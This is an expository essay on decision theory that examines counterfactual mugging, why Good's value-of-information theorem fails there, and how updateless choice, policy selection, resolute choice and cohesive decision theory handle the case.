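An agent that updates on seeing tails can still have a reason to pay if it expects more games. Suppose Omega bases its predictions on the agent's record, so that one refusal means the agent never wins the prize again, and each game has a probability *d* of being followed by another. The agent can then expect *d*/(1 − *d*) further games, each worth an average of $4,950 to an agent that pays. Paying is therefore better when *d* is above about 2%. If Omega instead predicts each choice without relying on the record, paying now doesn't affect later predictions, so a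 CDT agent has no reason to pay even in a long series. An EDT agent might still pay, because paying now is evidence that it would pay in later games, and therefore that Omega will predict payment when the coin lands heads.

In either case, the reason to pay comes from future tosses, and Nesov's version has none. Even in a long series, an updating agent that has seen tails and knows it is in the last game is in the same position, and it keeps the $100.

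## Why does free information hurt here when a theorem says it cannot?

The statistician I. J. Good proved the theorem in 1967, and his proof is sound. Counterfactual mugging must therefore break one of the theorem's assumptions, because learning how the coin fell leaves an updating agent worse off ex ante.

### The theorem and its proof

According to Good's theorem, if you can learn the answer to a question for free before choosing one of several acts, the ex ante expected utility of learning first is never lower than that of choosing straight away. It is higher unless a single act would be best whatever the answer.

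Good was replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone with a probability based on present evidence should bother making new observations. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* (1990) that Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of the theorem in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and Leonard Savage had proved a form of it in his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

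For the proof, let *a* be an act, *s* a state of the world and *e* a possible answer to the question. *P* is your present probability and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of doing *a* in state *s*.

```
1. Expected utility of act a, once you have learned e:
      EU(a | e) = sum over s of  P(s | e) × u(a, s)

2. Expected utility of act a now, split up by the possible answers:
      EU(a) = sum over e of  P(e) × EU(a | e)

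3. Choosing now, you take one act for all the answers:
      NOW   = max over a of [ sum over e of  P(e) × EU(a | e) ]

4. Learning first, you take the best act for each answer:
      LEARN = sum over e of  P(e) × [ max over a of  EU(a | e) ]

5. LEARN is at least as great as NOW.
```

The second step holds because your present probability for a state is the average of the probabilities you would have after each answer, weighted by how likely the answers are. For the last step, let *a*\* be the best act now. Whatever answer you learn, *a*\* is still available, so the best act given that answer is at least as good as *a*\* given that answer. LEARN therefore does at least as well as NOW for each answer, and so also on average.

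Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, gives an ordinary example. Horses A and B are equally likely to win tomorrow's race. You can bet on either, winning $1 if it wins and losing $2 if it doesn't, or you can stay out. An accurate weather forecast is available for free, and rain and sunshine are equally likely. A has a three-quarters chance of winning in the rain, and B has a three-quarters chance in sunshine. The expected payoffs in dollars are:

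| | Rain | Sunshine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A | +0.25 | −1.25 | −0.50 |
| Bet on B | −1.25 | +0.25 | −0.50 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best act for the weather | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Without the forecast, you should stay out, so your expected gain is zero. With it, you bet on A if the forecast is rain and on B otherwise, and your expected gain is 25 cents, which is the value of the information. You would still lose $2 in a quarter of cases. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about expected gains.

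In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the reasoning to tax policy. A government that wants the highest total income could impose the best single tax regime on the whole United States, or it could give each state the regime that is best for that state. The total can't be lower under the second scheme, since no state does worse than it would under the uniform regime.

### What the proof takes for granted

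Skyrms sets out several assumptions that Good's proof leaves implicit, and later writers have added to them. Together they come to this:

- The agent maximises expected utility, both before and after it learns the answer.
- It updates by conditionalisation, and is certain beforehand that it will. Neth describes Ann, who can bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin, winning $1 or losing $2. She thinks there is a probability ε that seeing the first toss will tempt her into the gambler's fallacy, so that she takes a bet worth −50 cents. For her, seeing the first toss is worth −ε/2 dollars, even if she would in fact have reasoned perfectly.
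- The possible answers form a *partition*, which means that exactly one of them is true and the agent learns which.
- Learning changes only the agent's beliefs. It leaves the same acts available, and each act has the same worth in each state as before.
- The states don't depend on what the agent does, and that includes the act of finding out.

The last two assumptions fail whenever a test interferes with the thing tested. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello, whose job is to keep a match dry, assures Abbott that it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to make sure. In *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*, Pruss (2026) gives the example of a bet that a car has more than ten gallons of petrol in its tank. Starting the engine to read the gauge would burn some of that petrol.

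Finding something out can also matter without physically changing anything, if a predictor has already acted on a prediction that you would find it out. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives an example. A reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she foresaw that you would look out of the window to see whether it was raining, and $2 in a white box if she foresaw that you wouldn't. You think the two predictions are equally likely, and you follow CDT. If you don't look, your best choice is the white box, worth $1 on average. If you do look, you become confident that she foresaw it and take the black box, worth 50 cents by your original probabilities. Looking costs you 50 cents, although the weather has nothing to do with the boxes.

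*The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz, 2023) traces such cases to failures of probabilistic independence between acts and states, which Savage's framework assumes but does not state in its formalism. CDT never advises against free evidence when gathering it tells you nothing about the state of the world. Otherwise, both CDT and EDT may advise against it.

### A version in which you can decline to look

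Nesov's original case doesn't allow a direct test of the theorem, because Omega asks for money only on tails, so anyone who hears the request already knows how the coin landed. Graves (1989) points out that Good conflated two problems, whether to use evidence you already have and whether to acquire evidence you could get for free. Nesov's player faces only the first problem, but a small change to the game adds the second.

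Omega tosses the coin, covers it with a cup and explains the rules. You can decide now, without looking, whether to hand over $100 if the coin is tails, and Omega will hold you to it. Or you can lift the cup for free and then decide. Omega predicts whether you would pay on tails under the option you choose. If you look and see heads, the prediction is about what you would have decided had you seen tails.

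If you decide without looking at the coin, agreeing to pay is worth $4,950 by Nesov's calculation and refusing is worth nothing, so you agree. If you look and see tails, you are in the same position as Nesov's player, and as an updating agent you refuse. If you look and see heads, Omega has foreseen that you would have refused on tails, so it sends nothing. You get $0 either way, so the value of the information is $0 − $4,950 = −$4,950.

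An updating agent that understood the game would pay up to $4,950 to avoid seeing the coin. The loss from looking shrinks as Omega becomes less reliable. It is $2,450 at 75% accuracy and zero at 50.5% or below, where even an agent that decides without looking has no reason to pay Omega.

For a CDT agent facing an Omega that relied on DNA, the information would be worth nothing, because the agent would refuse to pay whether or not it had lifted the cup. That is consistent with Good's theorem, but only because this agent had given up the $4,950 before it looked.

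### The plan worth $5,000

If you apply the theorem to this game in the same way as to the horse race, the coin takes the place of the weather:

| | Tails | Heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | −100 | +10,000 | 4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best act for the coin | 0 | +10,000 | 5,000 |

By this reckoning, looking is worth $5,000, $50 more than deciding without looking. The extra $50 is the $100 you would save on tails times the one-half chance of tails. To get it, you would have to refuse to pay when you saw tails and still collect a payer's reward when you saw heads.

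Nobody can get the result in the bottom row, which is $10,000 on heads and no loss on tails. Omega sends the $10,000 on heads only to someone who would have paid on seeing tails, and a person who follows this plan would have refused. The top row gives $10,000 on heads because it describes a person who also loses $100 on tails. In the horse race, you could combine the best parts of different rows because your bet on A in the rain pays the same whatever you would have done in sunshine.

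The calculation would be right in a slightly different game. Suppose that Omega, after showing you heads, asked whether you would have paid, and predicted only your answer to that question. Everyone who saw heads would say yes and collect $10,000, and everyone who saw tails would refuse. Looking would then be worth $5,000, and the value of information would be +$50, as Good's theorem implies. This game differs from the original because your reward on heads no longer depends on your choice on tails.

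The same mistaken calculation appears in Newcomb's problem if the player may look inside the closed box, as Skyrms and Schwarz both allow. The predictor has taken this offer into account and is just as accurate as before. An EDT agent declines to look because it knows that after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, looking would cut its expected payoff from $990,000 to $11,000. But an agent that fully expects to decline the offer and take one box also believes that the closed box is almost certainly full. With that belief, Good's formula makes looking appear to be worth nearly $1,001,000. Schwarz calls this "clearly wrong" and describes the step of the proof that produces it as a shortcut that doesn't follow from Savage's decision theory.

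### The assumption that fails

Skyrms notes that the proof uses the same symbols for acts and states before and after the experiment. This assumes that the experiment doesn't affect the state in any relevant way and that each act has the same consequences afterwards as it did before. In the cup game, agreeing to pay without looking brings $10,000 on heads, but an updating agent that agrees after seeing heads gets nothing.

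One could instead define the states to include Omega's prediction as well as the coin's outcome. Looking then doesn't change the payoffs. In the state "heads, and Omega predicts payment", you get $10,000 whether or not you looked. But the probabilities of the states now depend on your act, since Omega is certain to predict payment if you agree without looking and refusal if you look. The assumption that fails is now that states don't depend on acts, rather than the one about payoffs. Which assumption one blames depends partly on how one describes the states, because Omega responds to how you choose under either description.

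Schwarz restates the theorem in a way that avoids this ambiguity, by working with the probabilities of final outcomes and leaving out the division into states. Among the conditions he needs are these two, here in words:

```
(i)   Each answer is as likely if you look as it is if you don't look
      and choose any given act.

(ii)  Given an answer, each act is as likely to bring you any given
      outcome whether you choose it after finding out the answer or
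      without finding it out.
```

The cup game satisfies (i), since the coin has an even chance of being heads whatever you do. It violates (ii), and it does so in only one of the four combinations of coin and choice:

| Coin and choice | Chosen blind | Chosen by an updating agent after looking |
|---|---|---|
| Tails, pay | −$100 | −$100 |
| Tails, refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Heads, pay | +$10,000 | $0 |
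| Heads, refuse | $0 | $0 |

The entire loss comes from the third row. It is easy to overlook after tails, because looking doesn't change either row that describes a player who has seen tails.

Schwarz classes Newcomb's problem with a peek as a violation of (i) instead, because the probability of finding the closed box empty is low if you take one box without looking and high if you look. His example of a violation of (ii) is a choice between a crime novel and a biography. You prefer the novel, but if you first read a plot summary and learn who the villain is, you would rather have the biography. As in the counterfactual mugging, the information lowers the value of an act without changing the probabilities. But the novel loses its value because of what the reader knows, whereas Omega withholds the money because of what the agent would do.

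Pruss arrives at a similar pair of requirements for experiments. The result must not depend on whether you learn it, and once the result is fixed, learning it must not change the expected utility of any bet. Covering the coin with a cup ensures that the first requirement is met, but the way Omega pays violates the second.

### Making an act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow also doubt that "look before you leap" is always good advice, and they replace it with a weaker principle they call Conditionality. Under this principle, a rational agent will let her choice depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can do so at no cost.

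Letting a choice depend on the answer to a question gives you more options. Suppose you can bet on heads or tails in a coming toss, and the question is whether it will rain. You now have four options: heads if it rains and tails if not, tails if it rains and heads if not, heads either way, and tails either way. The last two are the original options, and adding options can't make the best one worse. This argument assumes only that your preferences can be represented by a single numerical ranking of the options, not that you maximize expected utility. You also don't have to learn the answer, since you could program a computer to place your bet according to a fact that you will never discover.

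Good's theorem follows from Conditionality and two further claims. The first, which Ahmed and Salow call Questions, is that any observation completely answers some question you could have specified beforehand. The second, Equivalence, is that learning the answer and then choosing leads to the same outcome as choosing from the longer menu.

Their unmarked clock is a counterexample to Questions. Its single hand can point in any of sixty directions, and a glance tells you the direction only to within one place. If the hand points to 52, you learn that it points to 51, 52 or 53, and two of those three numbers are odd. You can bet on odd or on even for 60 cents each, and a winning bet pays $1. Without looking, you buy neither bet. After a glance, you are always two-thirds confident that the losing bet will win, so you buy it and lose 60 cents. The possible answers overlap, since a hand at 52 tells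 you 51 to 53 and a hand at 53 tells you 52 to 54, so they don't form a partition. The cup game doesn't have this problem, because you can see exactly whether the coin is heads or tails.

Their other counterexample is to Equivalence and concerns attitudes to risk. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Many of them also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. A single draw from a hundred numbered lottery tickets can settle the outcomes in both choices, so that the options in each pair differ only if the number drawn is 11 or lower. Someone who learns that the number is in that range then faces the same choice in both cases, between a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million and a certain $1 million. Whichever she is now willing to take, it is an option that she rejected earlier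 in one of the two cases. If such preferences are rational, which is disputed, she has reason to avoid the information.

In the cup game, the question is whether the coin is heads or tails, and the longer menu has four patterns. The middle column below shows each pattern's value under the payoff table that led to the $5,000 plan, and the last column shows its actual value under Omega's rules.

| Pattern | Value by the payoff table | Actual value |
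|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails, "pay" on heads | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails, "refuse" on heads | −$50 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails, "pay" on heads | $5,000 | $0 |
| Refuse on tails, "refuse" on heads | $0 | $0 |

What you say on heads has no effect, so the four patterns reduce to the two options you had at the start. Conditionality therefore still holds in the cup game, though it is of little use there. You can still get $4,950 when you choose from the longer menu, so the extra patterns neither help nor hurt. The pattern apparently worth $5,000 is a well-defined function from coin to prize, and the formal version of the principle would count it as an act. But the principle covers only dependence that you can freely bring about, and you can't bring about this one.

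Equivalence fails here. Choosing from the longer menu before looking leads the agent to pay on tails and is worth $4,950, whereas choosing after looking leads it to refuse and is worth nothing. This time the agent's attitude to risk isn't the cause. Ahmed and Salow note that Equivalence follows, with modest further assumptions, from the *independence axiom*, the principle that a preference between two options shouldn't depend on prizes they have in common. The updating agent obeys that axiom, but applying it after tails requires comparing paying with refusing while holding the prize on heads fixed. No two options in the cup game differ on tails and agree on heads, because refusing to pay $100 on tails also forfeits the $10,000 on heads. Similarly, a government couldn't choose the best tax regime for Alabama and Wyoming separately if Alabama's regime determined incomes in Wyoming.

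### Whether looking was ever free

The standard defence of Good's theorem against apparent exceptions is that the information must carry a hidden cost. Wheeler describes this reply in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* before criticising the broader doctrine. In the cup game, a defender would say that lifting the cup costs $10,000 on heads, so the information isn't free.

This is a fair defence of Good's mathematics, since his theorem doesn't cover a case in which looking changes the value of an act, but it is misleading about where the cost comes from. Suppose an agent lifted the cup and then paid on tails anyway. Omega would foresee this and send the reward on heads, so looking would have an expected value of $4,950, the same as deciding blind. Costello's match, by contrast, is useless once he has lit it, whatever he does next. Lifting the cup costs an agent money only if the agent will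 use what it learns to reconsider paying.

Game theorists know a similar effect. Wheeler takes an example from Martin Osborne's textbook, in which two players don't know which of two equally likely states they are in. While neither knows, one player has a safe choice that suits either state, the other can count on her making it, and each receives a payoff of 2. If she learns the state and he knows that she has, he can be sure she will switch to the choice that exploits it, so he protects himself and she gets at most 1.5. Osborne held that this could happen only in games, because a person deciding alone can always ignore what she has learned. Wheeler disputes that. Only one person chooses in the cup game, but Omega adjusts to her expected choice as an opponent would.

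Free information also hurts in Alice's card game from *Embedded Agency*, where Bob reasons well about Alice but is not a predictor like Omega. If Alice chooses by her updated beliefs, seeing her own card raises her average loss from 25 cents to 50, so the value of seeing it is −25 cents. Under Good's formula, she would expect to lose only 12.5 cents on average, by showing low cards for free and hiding high ones from a Bob who still thinks the odds are even.

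Savage explained the appeal of the theorem by saying that "the person is free to ignore the observation". In the cup game, an agent that looked and then chose as though it hadn't would lose nothing. A reply to the essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* makes a stronger claim, that a rational agent should never have reason to fear information unless someone is punishing it, at their own expense, for learning. Omega doesn't punish learning, since it rewards those who look and pay. But an updating agent can foresee that it won't ignore the coin once it has seen it, so its best protection is not to look. Nesov's player doesn't have that option.

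## How does choosing a policy before observing avoid the loss?

After seeing tails, an updating agent refuses to pay Omega because it chooses using probabilities that give heads no weight. To gain the expected $4,950, it needs either a contract that makes refusing on tails more expensive or a different way of choosing. Updateless choice works without a contract, even if the agent first hears of the game after the coin lands tails.

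### A penalty for refusing

The contract that Nesov describes in *Counterfactual Mugging*, for a player with advance notice, costs her $1,000 if she refuses Omega. It changes her options on tails as follows:

```
                       Pay       Refuse
Without the contract  −$100          $0
With the contract     −$100     −$1,000
```

She still updates on tails, but refusing would now cost her $900 more than paying, so she pays and never incurs the penalty.

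If the penalty were certain, any amount above $100 would be enough. A $1,000 penalty works even with weak enforcement, as long as the third party is more than 10% likely to collect, because a 10% chance of losing $1,000 costs $100 on average.

The contract, or any other device that forces payment, is worth up to $4,950 before the toss to an updating agent that would otherwise refuse to pay. An agent that bought it at that price would finish $5,050 ahead on heads and $5,050 behind on tails, which is an even bet on the coin. The contract is worth less if Omega is less accurate, and nothing at the 50.5% accuracy threshold.

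The third party also has to be someone who won't cancel the contract. Suppose it would keep the $1,000 penalty if the agent refused to pay Omega. After tails, it expects to get nothing, because the agent is going to pay. It would therefore gain by selling the agent a release for $50, and the agent would gain by buying one instead of giving Omega $100. But Omega would foresee the sale and send nothing on heads, so the agent would lose $50 on tails and gain nothing on heads. That is an average loss of $25, which is worse than having no contract.

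Even a reliable contract covers only the games the agent thought of in advance. One commenter under Nesov's post suggests generalising such commitments by making each decision on the spot, according to what one would have committed to. The essay *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* describes this as forming commitments retroactively, and explains that an agent can't think through every possible commitment when it first comes into existence.

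### Dai's program, line by line

Here is Dai's program from *Towards a New Decision Theory*, with the sides of the coin relabelled and the lines numbered:

```
1  def P(coin):
2      AI_balance = 100
3      if coin == "tails":
4          if S("tails") == "give $100":
5              AI_balance -= 100
6      if coin == "heads":
7          if Omega_Predict(S, "tails") == "give $100":
8              AI_balance += 10000
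```

Line 1 defines the world as a program, P, whose only input is the result of the toss. Line 2 starts the agent with $100. S is the agent's decision procedure, which takes the agent's observations as input and returns its action.

Lines 3 to 5 cover tails. The agent receives the input "tails", and if S returns "give $100", the agent's balance drops to zero. Lines 6 to 8 cover heads, where nobody asks the agent for anything. Line 7 still contains "tails" because Omega works out what S would return for that input. If S would return "give $100", line 8 adds the reward.

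The agent wants to maximise its average balance over the two runs of the program, each with a weight of one half. With a perfect Omega, its two possible outputs on tails compare as follows:

```
S("tails") = "give $100":   0.5 × 0   + 0.5 × 10,100  = $5,050
S("tails") = "refuse":      0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100     = $100
```

Giving the $100 is better by $4,950 in expectation. "Before observing" refers to the probabilities the agent uses, so it can do this calculation even after Omega has announced tails. An agent that updated on the announcement would count only the tails outcome.

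Dai's procedure has no separate step for updating. The agent may ignore a program if that program never calls S with the input the agent has received and is logically independent of what S returns, which has the same effect as setting the program's probability to zero. In the heads run, the world never calls S with the request for money, but the result of line 7 depends on what S would return for that request, so the agent has to count that run.

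The agent knows the coin landed tails. Suppose someone announces tails and then offers it a bet that wins $1 million if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. If the coin lands heads, nobody offers the bet, and no predictor acts on whether the agent would accept it. Accepting would cost $1 in the tails run and change nothing in the heads run, so the agent declines, as an updating agent would. The weight of one half on heads affects its choice only when something in the heads run depends on that choice.

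The calculation also needs an estimate of how closely Omega's prediction follows S. Dai proposes that the agent consider the logical consequences of each possible output. If S returns "give $100" on tails, any program that calls S with that input gets the same answer, as does any program logically equivalent to S. Omega could therefore predict S by proof or analysis, and the agent need not suspect that it is a simulation. Dai proposes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate these links but leaves open how it should work.

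### Choosing the whole map

A comment under Dai's post describes the agent's task using a table that its creator would write, given enough time and computing power, listing the best output for every input the agent might receive. When the agent receives an input, it should work out what the table would contain for that input and return the entry. When writing the agent's code, the creator doesn't know how Omega's coin will land, so the entry for "tails" is "give $100".

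The table is a policy, but Dai's original procedure chooses only one output, for the input at hand. McAllister's 2011 note *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* gives the formula, in which X is the input and Y is a possible output. E lists one possible history for each program the agent cares about, and U(E) is the utility of those histories together. M, the mathematical intuition, gives the probability of E if the agent returned Y on receiving X.

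```
EU_X(Y) = sum over E of  M(X, Y, E) × U(E)
Return the output Y with the highest EU_X(Y).
```

Dai had assumed that an agent choosing the best output for each input would have the best policy overall. In 2010 he found an example where this could fail. Omega copies you, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to choose A or B without communicating. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise they get nothing.

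Copy 1 considers returning A and has to estimate what copy 2 would then do. If it concludes that copy 2 would do the same, then by symmetry copy 2 would also match a choice of B, so both outputs seem worth nothing. If it concludes that copy 2 would do the opposite, both outputs seem worth $10, so copy 1 breaks the tie, say by taking A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so neither gets anything.

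The first version could still succeed if the agent's intuition happened to lead copy 1 to believe that copy 2 would choose B whatever copy 1 did, and copy 2 to believe that copy 1 would choose A. But the formula does not ensure that the copies' beliefs match in this way.

In the revised version, the agent compares whole maps from inputs to outputs. McAllister writes *f* for such a map and *f*\* for the best one:

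```
EU(f) = sum over E of  M(f, E) × U(E)
f*    = the map with the highest EU(f)
Return f*(X).
```

The copying game has four maps:

| Output of copy 1 | Output of copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two maps are equally good, so the agent needs to break a tie. But the search for *f*\* doesn't use the input, so both copies do the same calculation and choose the same map. If they choose the second map in the table, copy 1 looks up its number and returns A, and copy 2 looks up its number and returns B.

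In Nesov's game, both versions pay, because the payoffs depend on the agent's action for only one input. The formula can represent the game by treating the runs on tails and heads as two programs, so that E is a pair of histories. With a perfect Omega, a map that pays on tails is certain to produce balances of $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads. U averages these to $5,050, and M covers only the agent's uncertainty about what the programs will do.

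Soares and Fallenstein use the name *policy selection* for choosing a map from observations to actions, and they separate it from Dai's idea about logical consequences. They argue that an agent that selects policies can always choose to act as an updating agent would, but an updating agent can't always act on the best policy, so if the two differ, the agent that selects policies must do better. This is correct for ex ante expected utility, which the agent maximises when it selects a policy, but on tails the updating agent still finishes $100 richer.

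In Soares and Fallenstein's example of the artificial stock trader and the researcher's virus, an agent that selects policies refuses to send the money even after it sees the virus. They remark that it acts as though it couldn't tell whether it was really seeing the virus or was only the researcher's prediction. But it doesn't have to believe it might be the prediction.

How the agent evaluates each policy also matters. Suppose the researcher makes his prediction from a copy of the agent's original source code, taken before the agent could modify itself. Soares and Fallenstein find that a CDT agent that selects policies would still pay, because nothing it does now can causally affect the copy. The agent avoids this loss only if it also considers the logical connection between its reasoning and the copy's, and they say there is not yet a fully satisfactory account of such connections. An Omega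 that relied on DNA would cause the same difficulty in counterfactual mugging.

### When the best policy is to update

In most decisions, choosing a policy before observing leads to the same act as updating on the observation and then choosing. The two always agree if the payoff after each observation depends only on what the agent does after that observation, and not on what it would have done after a different one.

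For a proof, let *e* be a possible observation and *s* a state of the world, and let *f*(*e*) be the act that policy *f* assigns to *e*. Assume the probabilities of the observations and states don't depend on the policy.

```
1. Expected utility of a policy, by the beliefs held before observing:
      EU(f) = sum over e of  P(e) × [ sum over s of  P(s | e) × u(f(e), s) ]

2. The part in brackets is the updated expected utility of the act f(e):
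      EU(f) = sum over e of  P(e) × EU(f(e) | e)

3. Each act f(e) appears in only one term of this sum.

4. So f is best if and only if f(e) has the highest EU(a | e)
   for every observation e that has some probability of occurring.
```

The last step follows because, if the policy assigned an inferior act to some possible observation, replacing that act with a better one would raise the term for that observation and leave the others unchanged, so the policy would not have been the best. An updating agent chooses the act with the highest EU(*a* | *e*) after observing *e*, as the best policy requires. The value of that policy is therefore the value of learning first in Good's theorem.

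The result also explains why updating is a useful shortcut. With ten possible observations and two acts, there are 1,024 policies to compare. An agent that has made its observation and knows that the condition holds only has to compare two acts, and can ignore what it would have done in the other nine cases.

In Nesov's game, the third step fails:

```
EU(f) = 0.5 × (payoff on tails if you do f(tails) on tails)
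      + 0.5 × (payoff on heads if you would do f(tails) on tails)
```

The act *f*(tails) appears in both terms. An agent that updates after seeing tails drops the second term, which contains the $10,000. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes violates a different assumption, because what the agent would do if it saw the million affects how likely the agent is to see it.

The condition guarantees that the two methods agree, but they can also agree without it. If the reward on heads were $99, it would still depend on what the agent would do on tails, but both an updating agent and a policy-selecting agent would refuse to pay.

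Dai's urn example shows how an agent that never explicitly updates can still learn from evidence. An urn contains five red and five white balls. Each time a ball is drawn, the agent, which has seen all the earlier balls, states its probability that this one is red. Its score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up, so a confident wrong answer lowers its score sharply. The agent looks for the function from histories to predictions that has the highest average score over all possible orders of the balls.

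After a first red ball, four of the nine remaining balls are red, so if the agent says *p*, its average score on the second ball is (4/9) log *p* + (5/9) log (1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* is 4/9, the same answer that an updating agent would give. The orders that begin with a white ball don't affect the calculation, because their scores don't depend on what the agent would have said after a red one.

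In Dai's sample run, the balls come out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, white, white, white, and the agent's first four predictions are 1/2, 4/9, 3/8 and 3/7. No red balls remain after the seventh draw, so the agent gives red a probability of zero from then on. Its total score is about −7.98. It would get the same total for any order, since there are 252 equally likely arrangements and the base-2 logarithm of 252 is about 7.98. An agent that always said one half would score −10. If a predictor deducted points in the orders that begin with white, based on what the agent would have said after a first red ball, 4/9 might no longer be the best answer after that ball.

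Hanany and Klibanoff define *dynamic consistency* as the requirement that updated preferences respect the choices one would have made beforehand for each contingency, and they call it the primary justification for Bayesian updating. Updating preserves the earlier plan in problems that satisfy the condition above, but not in counterfactual mugging, so this justification doesn't apply there.

### Resolute choice and cohesive decision theory

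Philosophers were already studying conflicts between plans and later choices when Nesov wrote his post. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), a person has a dynamic choice problem when a series of choices serves her concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to them. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* calls a plan rationally choosable if you could rationally settle on it when you were sure to follow it, and rationally implementable if you could carry it out by choosing rationally at each step. For an updating agent, "if asked, pay" is choosable before the toss but not implementable after tails.

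Edward McClennen's 1990 book on dynamic choice compares three ways of dealing with such a gap. Suppose the contract with the third party costs $1,000 before the toss. A *myopic* chooser plans to pay, assumes she will follow through, and doesn't buy the contract. After tails she changes her mind, so she can expect $0. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts that she will change her mind and buys the contract, so she can expect $3,950. A *resolute* chooser sticks to the plan without a contract, so she can expect $4,950.

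The resolute chooser selects a plan using the probabilities she has when she makes it. After tails, she knows that the $10,000 is out of reach, but she treats the plan as settling what to do. It is hard to explain why she should. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen wants her to be able to defend the plan both when she makes it and when she has to carry it out. He argues that planning coordinates her choices over time and so saves resources that she values at both times.

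This defence only partly works for counterfactual mugging. On tails, the resolute chooser has lost $100 and the sophisticated chooser $1,100, so resolve is cheaper than a contract from either standpoint. But someone who made the plan and then dropped it would have lost nothing. Bermúdez (2010) makes a general objection of this kind, that resolute choice can't guide action from the perspective that makes it seem compelling. Here, resolve looks best before the toss, but the chooser has to act after it.

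Resolute choice also requires an earlier plan, and Nesov's player had no chance to make one. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, proposes a rule that doesn't require one. He is replying to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who describe an agent, Eve, to whom Satan offers infinitely many pieces of an apple. She is better off taking any given piece, whatever she does about the others, but if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden. Standard decision theory leads her to take them all. They attribute this outcome to her inability to bind herself to a plan, and don't count it against the theory. Meacham objects that Eve would be in a different situation if she could bind herself, and that some decision rules avoid her expulsion even when she can't.

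His own example of such a rule is *cohesive decision theory*. A decision problem, as he defines it, consists of an agent's current probabilities, her utilities and the acts available to her. A *comprehensive strategy*, CS, assigns an act to every decision problem she could face. Its value is:

```
CoEU(CS) = sum over w of  ic(w : CS) × iu(w)
```

Here *w* is a possible world, *iu* is the agent's initial utility function, and *ic*(*w* : CS) is her initial probability for *w*, supposing she follows the strategy. An evidential version conditions on her following it, and a causal version considers what following it would bring about. The agent should do what the best strategy prescribes for her current problem. If a best strategy has her pay when tails is certain and Omega is asking, she may pay, even if she never resolved to beforehand.

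What she has learned still affects what she does, because her current probabilities are part of the decision problem that the strategy responds to. It doesn't affect which strategy counts as best. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the agent chooses | When it chooses | Probabilities it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, then updating | Whether to sign, and later whether to pay | Before the toss and again after tails | Ex ante for signing, updated for paying |
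| Dai's first version | An output for the input it has received | On receiving the input | Fixed weights on the possible runs of the world |
| Dai's revised version | A whole map from inputs to outputs | At any time, since the search doesn't use the input | The same fixed weights |
| Policy selection | A map from observations to acts | Before it conditions on what it observes | Those held before observing |
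| Resolute choice | A plan, which it then carries out | When it makes the plan | Those held when it made the plan |
| Cohesive decision theory | A strategy for every decision problem | Whenever it has to act | Initial ones, which may be purely hypothetical |

All six lead to paying in Nesov's game if the agent has had the chance to use them. The contract and resolute choice, however, require the agent to have done something before the toss. The others can apply to someone who first hears of the game on tails, though whether that person should pay may then depend on which earlier beliefs count as the starting point.

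Meacham admits that his rule has counterintuitive results. Under it, an alcoholic should go to the bar to enjoy the atmosphere, even though she believes she will probably start drinking there, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. The same thing can happen with Omega. Suppose an agent accepts cohesive decision theory but thinks that, without a contract, she has only a 10% chance of bringing herself to pay on tails. The contract costs $1,000. The best strategy is to decline it and pay anyway, which is worth $4,950, against $3,950 for buying it, so under the theory she should decline. But if Omega predicts payment with the same 10% probability, declining is really worth only $495 to her, which is $3,455 less than buying the contract.

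## Does a commitment cover a coin that has already been tossed?

A commitment can cover a coin that has already been tossed. A CDT agent that binds itself today to pay Omega gains $4,950 in expectation even if Omega tossed the coin last week, as long as the agent hasn't learned the result and Omega hasn't yet made its prediction. Nesov's player is too late to commit, because she first hears of the game when Omega tells her that the coin fell tails. Updateless choice requires her to act on the beliefs she would have held beforehand, but she had never thought about Omega, so someone has to specify those beliefs.

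### Three dates

The answer depends on the order in which Omega tosses the coin, the agent learns the result, and Omega makes its prediction. Suppose a CDT agent knows the rules and has one chance, on Wednesday, to bind itself to pay. Omega predicts perfectly and takes into account anything the agent has done before the prediction. The agent will refuse to pay on tails unless it binds itself. The table gives the agent's expected gain from binding itself, in dollars.

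| By Wednesday, has the agent learned "tails"? | By Wednesday, has Omega predicted? | Gain if the toss is still to come | Gain if the coin has landed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | +4,950 | +4,950 |
| No | Yes | −50 | −50 |
| Yes | No | −100 | −100 |
| Yes | Yes | −100 | −100 |

The last two columns are identical because the date of the toss doesn't enter the calculation. The agent needs only its probability of heads, *h*, and its probability that Omega has yet to predict, *k*:

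```
Gain from binding = h × k × 10,000 − (1 − h) × 100
```

A coin that landed under a cup last week still has a one-half probability of heads for an agent that hasn't looked. In the second row, the agent also doesn't know how the coin landed, but a binding made on Wednesday can't causally affect a prediction Omega made on Tuesday. The binding can only cost the agent $100 on tails, or $50 on average. In the last two rows, the agent knows it won't collect anything.

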